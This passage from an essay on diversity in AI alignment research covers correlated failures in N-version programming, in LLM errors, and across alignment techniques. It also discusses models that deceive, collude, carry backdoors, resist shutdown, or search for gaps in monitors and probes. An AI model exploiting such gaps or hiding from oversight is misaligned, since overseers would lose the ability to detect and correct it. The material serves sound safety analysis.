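Landemore and Sakai's review also lists Weymark's 2015 objection that the theorem is irrelevant to choices between two options. If there are only two states, condition 4 requires some solver to move from the worse one to the better one. That solver then succeeds from both starting points, which condition 3 forbids. So a project can't use the theorem to judge whether a diverse committee would be better at deciding to release a system or hold it back. At most, the theorem applies to the search for better techniques, where there are many possible solutions.

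### Luck, expertise and the shape of the problem

Hong and Page's rings are completely random, so the height of one point doesn't predict the height of the next. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) tested how this affects ability by scoring every solver separately on each half of a ring. A solver's performance on the first half explained only 1% of the variation in performance on the second half. The "best" solvers were lucky and would have had no particular advantage on a new problem.

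Holman and colleagues compare them to wine judges. At the California State Fair, Robert Hodgson secretly served judges the same wine several times. Only about 10% of them consistently rated it in the same medal range, and the judges who were consistent one year were no more likely than the others to be consistent the next.

To allow for expertise, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother. They assigned random heights to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, which created slopes that a solver could climb. A smoothing factor of 5 means the random points are five apart on average. With only a little smoothing, a solver's score on one ring began to predict its score on another. The best solvers also started to look like experts. Almost all of them had a step of 1, for climbing, and many had a step of 12, for jumping over valleys.

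Random groups kept their lead only up to a smoothing factor of about 4. Beyond that the best solvers won, though again by a small margin. At a factor of 6, they averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.756 for the random groups.

Other changes can reverse the result again. With a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers win when step lengths go up to 12, but the random groups win when they go up to 24. Larger groups also favour random selection over picking the best solvers. Reijula and Kuorikoski found a similar pattern when they added a staircase of rising values to the ring, which only solvers with the right steps could climb. The best solvers won when the group was small and climbing the staircase took few kinds of step. In a second model, where solutions were strings of yes-or-no decisions, they found no systematic difference between the groups.

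Landemore and Sakai screened 2,662 publications for their review and found eight simulation studies based closely on Hong and Page's model. All eight found that diverse groups do better on very unpredictable problems, while more able groups usually do better on predictable ones. Five of the eight used versions of the same program, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of independent studies. The review also reports that mixed groups did best on moderately and highly predictable problems, which neither side of the debate would have predicted from the theorem. In a relay, the best mix was 80–90% experts. When all members searched at once and the group adopted the best result of each round, it was 30–50% experts.

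None of this shows which kind of problem alignment is. Earlier studies of human groups give a little guidance. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, they found that diversity matters more in estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more in hard technical or mathematical problems. It also matters whether alignment is closer to what Irving calls Basinland or Adversaria. In Basinland, partial solutions add up, so a team that has made progress before is likely to make more, and the smooth rings are the better comparison. In Adversaria, a run of good results may mean very little, so a team's record is a poor guide to its ability.

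### What survives of the theorem

Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases and that "diversity doesn't really trump ability". Barrett wants to keep a mechanism called baton-passing, in which one solver takes over where another is stuck. This seems to me a correct reading of the four-state example, where solver 2 contributes only a single move, at b.

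Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, moves the question from searching to voting. In Karge's model each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. Let Δp be the margin by which an independent voter is likelier to approve the right option than any wrong one. One group has a margin larger by λ, and the other has a probability of copying that is smaller by ε. Karge's condition for the second, more diverse group to do better is:

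ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp)

When the probability of copying (π) is 0.2 and the competence margin (Δp) is 0.5, raising the margin to 0.6 helps about as much as lowering the probability of copying to 0.147. So a fairly small gain in independence can make up for a larger gap in competence. However, the formula compares the minimum chances of success that Karge can guarantee, and the group with the higher minimum may not do better in practice. Diversity here also means only lower correlation between voters, so the result belongs with the formulas for correlated errors and does not support Hong and Page's claim about searches.

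### Does alignment research meet the conditions?

Condition 3 is easy to meet, since no approach to alignment works everywhere. The others are more doubtful.

Alignment researchers do not all value the same outcomes. Jha and colleagues' three ideals can conflict, so a change that one team counts as progress may be a setback for another. Barrett argues that baton-passing can also work when people with different values bargain, which would make shared values less important. But a compromise that every team accepts could still be unsafe.

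Researchers can also make things worse, for instance when one team's fix undoes another's. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which solvers can reverse one another's moves and end in deadlock, and the diverse group has slightly less ability than in Hong and Page's original. Under these assumptions, the group chosen for ability does better. Romaniega considers them more realistic than Hong and Page's because they allow for disagreement and don't require copies of the same solver, but doesn't claim that the rival theorem has any social content. Romaniega uses it to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of assumptions.

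Condition 4 assumes that someone can always find the next improvement. For alignment, this is close to assuming that there are no shared blind spots, which is the point in dispute. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* proves that two solvers can succeed where neither would alone, but that a team of any size may fail if its members are not creative enough. If ten approaches are all stuck at the same point, an eleventh helps only if it includes the missing step.

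Nobody yet knows which approach will produce results either, and this was Hastings-Woodhouse's reason for giving each agenda its own team. It is a good reason for variety, but it differs from Hong and Page's. They assume that the best solvers are known and still argue against choosing them.

The hardest condition to meet is that everyone recognises an improvement when they see one. This follows from conditions 1 and 2 together. The simulation also depends on it, because every solver can read the height of a point without error. In alignment, the equivalent would be a reliable measure of how safe a system is.

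In the four-state example, suppose that solvers 1 and 2 work together, but a move counts only if solver 1 agrees that it is an improvement, and solver 1 can't see that c is better than b. Solver 1 then rejects solver 2's one useful move. The pair stops at b whenever it starts from a or b, and its average falls from 1 to 0.75, the same as solver 1 achieves alone. A project that funds an unusual approach but judges its results by the dominant approach's measures could lose the whole benefit in this way.

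Psychologists call a problem demonstrable if someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where the right answer is hard to demonstrate. Alignment has problems of both kinds. If one team finds a prompt that makes a model help with a crime, other teams can run the prompt and check, whatever approach they favour. If a team reports that its training method has removed a model's tendency to deceive, the others may have no test to distinguish success from better concealment. Baton-passing is therefore much more likely to work for finding flaws than for confirming that a system has none.

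## Do separately built programs and AI models make the same mistakes?

A second team can find flaws that the first team missed only if the two tend to miss different flaws. One way to encourage this is to keep the teams apart, so that neither can copy the other's mistakes. Software engineers tried this decades ago for programs that control aircraft and railways.

In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used two versions to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also wanted to use a second version to reduce the work of testing. They would run both programs on many cases and accept any output on which the two agreed, so nobody had to work out the right answer. This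 procedure misses an error whenever both programs give the same wrong output.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

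The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs had failed independently, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed all 323 of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test.

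About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. But programs with the same mistake don't always fail together. The cosine mistake caused joint failures on only eight tests, because it affected the four programs on different inputs.

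The experiment could only count errors that the reference program did not share. If the reference program and all 27 student programs had contained the same mistake, their outputs would have matched. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, and pointed out that such a mistake would only strengthen their conclusion.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence would suggest, not that it never works.

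### Why independent teams fail together

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This suggests that the students could have made the same mistakes without copying, because they found the same parts hard. Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out the mathematics of this explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

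For each input x, let θ(x) (theta) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on x. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over the inputs that the programs meet in use. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance:

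P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A calculation that assumes independence includes only the first term. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So in this model, programs written by programmers from a single population fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two inputs come up equally often. The easy one causes 2% of programs to fail and the hard one 18%. The average failure rate is 10%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 1% of the time. But they both fail on the easy input with probability 0.04% and on the hard one with probability 3.24%, an average of 1.64%.

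The effect is much larger if the difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs. Suppose 91% of programmers make a mistake on 10% of the inputs, and only 1% make a mistake on each of the rest. The average failure rate is still 10%, but two programs fail together 8.3% of the time. A majority vote among three programs fails 9.8% of the time, so it is hardly better than using one. On the hard inputs, the vote is worse than a single program because most programmers are wrong there.

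Alignment teams could also make the same mistakes without ever reading each other's work. If nearly everyone finds it natural to assume that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere, teams working independently will each make that assumption.

### Choosing methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on drawing all the programmers from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates of two methods on each input, then:

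P(both fail) = (average of θ_A × average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Let method A fail on 2% of occasions on input 1 and 18% on input 2, and let method B do the reverse:

| Pair of programs | Both fail on input 1 | Both fail on input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
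| Both written by method A | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| One by method A, one by method B | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

The mixed pair fails together about a third as often as independent programs would, although each program still fails 10% of the time.

For any two methods, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This follows from expanding (θ_A − θ_B)², whose average can't be negative. However, a mixed pair can fail together more often than the better of the two unmixed pairs. If method B failed 30% of the time on both inputs, a mixed pair would fail together 3% of the time, compared with 1.64% for two programs written by method A. Mixing would therefore be a good choice for a funder who didn't know which method was better, but it might not be if the funder knew that B was much worse.

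The difficulty is knowing which differences between methods count. Two programmers who use different languages may still find the same inputs hard.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study combined 23 models with five agent systems and three programming languages. The models included Claude 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 to 5.4, Gemini 2.5 and 3, and several Qwen and Gemma models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer flagship models. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

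Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found that, of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many agents used the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

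Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About two thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore removed nearly all the errors that only one program made, but when two programs in a group made the same mistake, the third could not outvote them.

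OpenAI's Codex agents did better than the rest, with no failures among their 11 admitted programs. Two faulty programs would have outvoted a Codex program in the same group, but an engineer could have used the disagreement to see where to look. A critic with a veto has the same advantage over one whose opinion is averaged with others.

### When two models are both wrong

Multiple-choice exams let researchers compare far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, they agreed on average 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random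 choice.

Comparing models with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. An option that looks right to anyone who half understands the question will attract people as well as models. The figures show that models tend to make the same errors, but not how much of this comes from similar training.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that, on the four-option questions, coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. They estimated that two models of average accuracy from the same company would choose the same wrong answer about 62% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

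A company's name can also be misleading about where a model came from. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. All the models in the study, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are now old.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and similarity. Their measure starts from how often two models agree, and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

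similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. Both teams took models from the same public leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be, though Kim and colleagues also found the pattern on a second leaderboard.

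Joint errors can become rarer even as the correlation between models' errors rises. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, and two better models are each wrong 2% of the time with a correlation of 0.6. By the joint-failure formula, the weaker models are both wrong 3.7% of the time and the better models 1.2%. But adding the second model reduces the chance of an error getting through by 63% in the weaker pair and only 39% in the better pair. As models improve, a second model's opinion may be worth less.

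Shared mistakes matter for laboratories that use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge from another company would still have this bias if the two models made similar mistakes. The judges came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, which newer models have since overtaken.

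Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong generalisation, an alignment approach in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Across 12 pairs of small models, the stronger model gained more from supervision on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike.

### Shared errors in forecasting

Forecasting is closer to research judgement than an exam is, because nobody knows the answer when forecasters give their opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models answered after the outcomes were known, and some of those outcomes may have been in their training data.

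Spiro defined a model's error as the probability it gave to yes minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen made almost no difference.

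These correlations make the models look more alike than they are. Every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so unpredictable events push the errors up or down together and account for some of the error the models share. If one forecaster gave every question a probability of 50% and another gave every question 60%, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, no matter how they had arrived at those numbers.

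All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common fault. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points. Before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters on the site tended to err in the same direction on the same topics. The comparison covers only five topics, but Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, people may not be a fully independent check on models either.

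### Which differences between models matter

The company that made a model is a poor predictor of where it will fail, so in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, ranging from the old GPT-4o mini to the more recent GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has also since replaced.

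Tieman and Markou measured the distance between two texts with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is text x followed by text y, the distance is:

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If y repeats patterns from x, the program needs little extra space to store y, and the distance is small. Two texts can also seem close just because they use similar characters in similar proportions. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou made the same comparison on scrambled copies of the texts and removed the part of the distance that was predictable from the scrambled copies.

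They then gave the models ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair chose the same wrong answer. Pairs that were further apart on the corrected measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. Shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the pairs closest on that measure to 0.086 for those furthest apart, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Differences in meaning were almost unrelated to shared wrong answers, which scored 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

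So two models can give very different answers to open-ended questions and still make the same mistakes. But the relationship Tieman and Markou found is modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216, and it depends on the correction. Without it, more distant pairs shared slightly more wrong answers. They also didn't test whether a panel of distant models makes better decisions, and Kim and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does. When they simulated a job market in which employers used models to rank applicants, employers hired better people with the latest models than with a more varied but less accurate selection.

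### What separate organisations guarantee

Keeping organisations separate prevents some shared errors. If one programmer types the wrong index into an array, the mistake stays in one program, and a majority vote among the programs will usually correct it. Similarly, a mislabelled dataset at one laboratory need not affect its competitors.

Working separately does not prevent errors that come from the problem itself or from what all the teams have learned. Knight and Leveson let their students use the same textbooks because programmers at rival companies would too. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Alignment researchers at different laboratories are less isolated than the students were, since they read each other's papers and often run the same benchmarks. Littlewood and Miller's model also implies that whether two teams have different employers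 matters less than whether their methods are prone to fail on different problems.

These experiments used exam questions and forecasts, which are only a proxy for the judgement of alignment researchers. An exam offers a few fixed options, while a researcher also decides what to investigate and which results to believe. Researchers therefore have more ways to differ, and their errors could be less correlated than the models' errors. On the other hand, exam questions and forecasts eventually have a right answer that reveals a shared mistake, while a question such as whether a system is concealing its aims may not. The results for models apply more directly where laboratories use models as judges or research agents. A closer test for human researchers would be to give separate teams the same model, with a hidden flaw known to the experimenters, and count how often every team misses it.

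## Do today's alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Researchers can also study when each alignment technique would fail. AI developers already plan to combine several techniques, an approach called defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse.

The idea is much older than AI. Nuclear plant operators need reliable equipment, but they also watch for faults and keep an emergency plan. The psychologist James Reason compared such protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

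Dung and Mai, whose study appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in conference proceedings in July 2026, prefer combining techniques to the older hope of finding one solution to alignment. They doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic. But combining techniques helps much less if they tend to fail together, so Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses that several techniques share.

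### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

They chose seven techniques that aim to make the system itself safe:

- **Learning from human feedback (RLHF):** training rewards the answers that people prefer.
- **Learning from AI feedback:** an AI model does the rating, guided by principles that people have written down.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker model supervises a stronger one.
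- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts things but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, trains the AIs on the combined result, and repeats the process with harder tasks.

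They then chose seven conditions that could defeat a wide range of techniques:

- **Safety tax:** the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
- **Capability growth:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should be checking one another cooperate against their developers.
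- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging whether someone has done a task well is not much easier than doing it.
- **Dangerous generalisation:** a model learns to behave well in training but behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table gives Dung and Mai's verdict on each combination. "Fails" marks a failure mode, which means a real chance of failure, not a certainty.

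| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
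| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Most of the entries follow from how the techniques work. RLHF breaks down once models are so far ahead of people that raters can't judge their answers. RLHF is safe from collusion because it has no second AI to collude with. Debate holds against early deception because mathematical results favour the honest side under ideal conditions. Representation engineering could probably counter emergent misalignment, since other researchers have linked it to internal features that correspond to "evil" personas.

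### Which combinations leave the fewest gaps

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes, and those five are all the failure modes that RLHF has. If the table is right, a company that already uses RLHF could add both of the others and still have no dependable fallback under any condition that threatens RLHF. Other additions would cover more:

| Technique added to RLHF | Failure modes shared with RLHF |
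|---|---|
| AI feedback | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong | 5 |
| Debate | 4 |
| Representation engineering | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | 1 |
| Scientist AI | 0, or 1 if "unclear" counts as failing |

Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to how companies build models today. RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all adjust a model that already has most of its abilities, and all depend on someone being able to judge the model's output. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues which shows that such techniques can fail together. The model in the experiment had a "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and training on deliberately difficult cases did not remove the backdoor, even in combination.

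Debate has five failure modes and representation engineering has two, but they share only one, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on combining them. Combining them may be difficult, because debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while today's models acquire most of their abilities before they are aligned. Scientist AI and representation engineering have no failure mode in common, even if every "unclear" rating counts as a failure. But Scientist AI would need a new way of building models, and nobody knows how well the two would work together.

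Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as a way of training models that don't resist being shut down, in case resistance becomes a serious problem. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique to a more reliable one whose failures overlap with those of existing techniques. This is the same trade-off as in Perrone and Cooper's rule for adding a member to a group.

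Unlike the other conditions, the safety tax depends on the developer's situation. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid expensive techniques for fear of falling behind, and think that a well-resourced public project could afford them. A single dominant project might therefore be able to use Scientist AI or iterated amplification where competing companies would not. This is a point in favour of concentration, provided that the project uses its freedom from competition to adopt such techniques.

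### The failure mode that nearly every technique shares

Six of the seven techniques depend on alignment training generalising safely. Developers can train a model only on situations they can create, and have to hope it behaves similarly in others.

Geoffrey Irving described a small failure of this kind in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Irving has since left the UK AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. Around 2022, Irving's team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that could answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better but doesn't want to rely on it, and mentions that Claude Fable, a much newer model, had mistaken a question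 about a rental contract for something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more systematic negative result. The researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI during midtraining, an extra stage between a model's general training and its final adjustment. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. This failure to generalise is less alarming than dangerous generalisation, but it means that developers can't count on this method to shape behaviour in realistic situations.

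Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about correlated failures through a different argument. *Returning to ARC* sorts most current research into understanding and shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. Christiano thinks the ways of shaping generalisation are "very correlated with one another". None of them will work if very capable models always end up doing whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details. Methods for monitoring and controlling a model could also all fail at about the same point, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Detecting a problem doesn't help much if nobody has another way to fix it.

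Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is superhuman across the board, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. This is a personal estimate from someone recruiting for an alternative approach, although Christiano gives ARC itself only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

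### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The entries are their own judgements, based on arguments and other people's experiments. They did not test the seven techniques under the seven conditions themselves.

The table probably makes some untried techniques look too good. RLHF has been used for years, so researchers know a lot about how it fails. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI are among the techniques with the fewest failure modes in the table, but Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification, and Scientist AI is still a proposal.

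Iterated amplification may fail when evaluation is hard, although Dung and Mai say that hard evaluation isn't relevant to it. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to give an argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw in it. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving thinks this problem could affect debate, amplification and AI feedback once AI is too advanced for people to supervise reliably. If so, iterated amplification shares a failure mode with the techniques it is supposed to complement.

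The number of shared failure modes also depends on how the conditions are divided into columns. The same four techniques fail under capability growth, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation. Capability growth and hard evaluation are closely related, since one reason RLHF fails with very capable models is that people can't evaluate their work. Merging all three conditions into one column would reduce the number of failure modes shared by RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation from five to three, though they would still be the most similar group.

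The table leaves out many of the protections that companies use. Dung and Mai deliberately excluded monitoring and safety evaluations, and say these are promising additions because they work so differently. Irving describes the leading companies' plans as a mixture of training a model's character, having models help supervise other models, and a lot of monitoring. We can't tell from the table whether that whole combination would fail at once.

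In three places, Dung and Mai's text also disagrees with their table:

- The table has iterated amplification holding against early deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. This would raise its number of failure modes from two to four.
- The table is unsure whether Scientist AI would fail under capability growth. The text calls this a failure mode.
- The table and the detailed analysis have representation engineering failing under dangerous generalisation, but the later discussion implies that it doesn't. In that case, it would have no failure mode in common with debate.

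None of these changes affects the five failure modes that RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share. They do affect which alternatives look best.

A more basic limitation is that the table contains no probabilities. Suppose 20% of future systems become deceptive early, and three techniques fail only on these systems, each with a 50% chance independent of the others. Each technique then fails for 10% of all systems, and all three fail for 2.5%. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent across all systems, but a quarter of the 10% expected if they always failed together. So two techniques marked "fail" in the same column may still be worth combining.

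Measurements on simpler protections support the general pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared pairs of checks on an AI agent's actions. Two language models missed the same dangerous actions far more often than a language model and a set of fixed rules did, though nobody was trying to get past the checks in these tests.

### What if the system looks for the gaps?

The most serious objection to counting overlaps is that a capable, misaligned system might try to get past the protections. Protections that would rarely fail together by accident may fail together when a system is searching for a way through them.

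A checksum, for example, is a number calculated from a file's contents. If the file is damaged by accident, the number almost certainly won't match any more. But someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to go with it, so the low probability of an accidental match doesn't protect against deliberate changes.

Suppose a monitor and an internal probe each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent. Harmful actions chosen at random would get past both 1% of the time, but a system that could identify the actions in that 1% and chose only those would get past both every time.

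*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of stacking many methods, accepts that a powerful enough system might push the correlation between failures to 1. But it argues that the system won't know exactly which protections it faces and can't find out without setting off an alarm. In the essay's example, a system that had to guess would have a 99% chance of being caught on its first attempt. The essay adds that some protections limit the system's capabilities, which makes it worse at defeating the others.

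This is a good answer as long as the protections stay secret. But laboratories publish a lot of their safety research, and language models learn from public text. A system could also learn about its protections if it helped build them.

Computer security experts have had the same argument about human intruders. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and its owner is uncertain about the attacker. They agree that identical copies of a defence add little against someone who can already defeat one. They recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. If two protections have no gap in common, even an attacker who knows both perfectly can't get past the pair. But designers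 can tailor a layer only to threats they have thought of, so a shared blind spot would remain.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 plan for early human-level AI, relies on "largely-independent lines of defense". Developers would train a model, audit it with several different methods, and return to an earlier stage of training if they found signs of misalignment. The plan expects about half a dozen methods to be enough, because to escape detection a model would have to hide signs of its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from tests. It doesn't expect this to hold for systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

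The plan also describes how gaps can line up even when the model isn't scheming. Each time developers catch a problem and train again, another misaligned model could pass by luck. Suppose the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, the same audits will leave 49% misaligned. Audits that caught 99.9% of misaligned models would lower that to about 2%. Extra methods that catch different problems are therefore most valuable when alignment is hard.

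The objection applies in Irving's Adversaria, where capable systems exploit any gap. One weak point can be fatal there, and a low number of overlaps may be falsely reassuring. The objection has less force in Basinland, where alignment is a search for good training outcomes and defence in depth works much as it does in ordinary engineering. Dung and Mai's table suits Basinland better, because it treats deception and collusion as two of seven conditions, when a deceptive system could also exploit the other five. For example, such a system could behave well in every test of how its training generalises.

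Which description is right may depend on how developers train and deploy their systems. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* points out that developers could be in Basinland without knowing it, and recommends techniques that would be useful in either case, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Reis and La Cava's proposal to combine behavioural and representational methods fits this advice. If training rewards a model for how its answers look, checking its internal activity might reveal what the training missed. Debate and representation engineering are one such pair of methods.

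Two methods that differ in kind can still depend on the same human judgement. Irving notes in a talk that methods for looking inside a model still need people to say which behaviour is good and which is bad. If those people mistake a persuasive answer for a true one, a probe trained on their labels will make the same mistake. Developers can also stop the probe from being an independent check by using it in training, since the model may then learn to hide from it. Dung and Mai similarly worry that representation engineering could teach a model to deceive more effectively. A laboratory that wants an independent check therefore has to keep at least one method out of training, even when using it there would improve the model's scores.

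## Have different methods caught errors that one approach missed?

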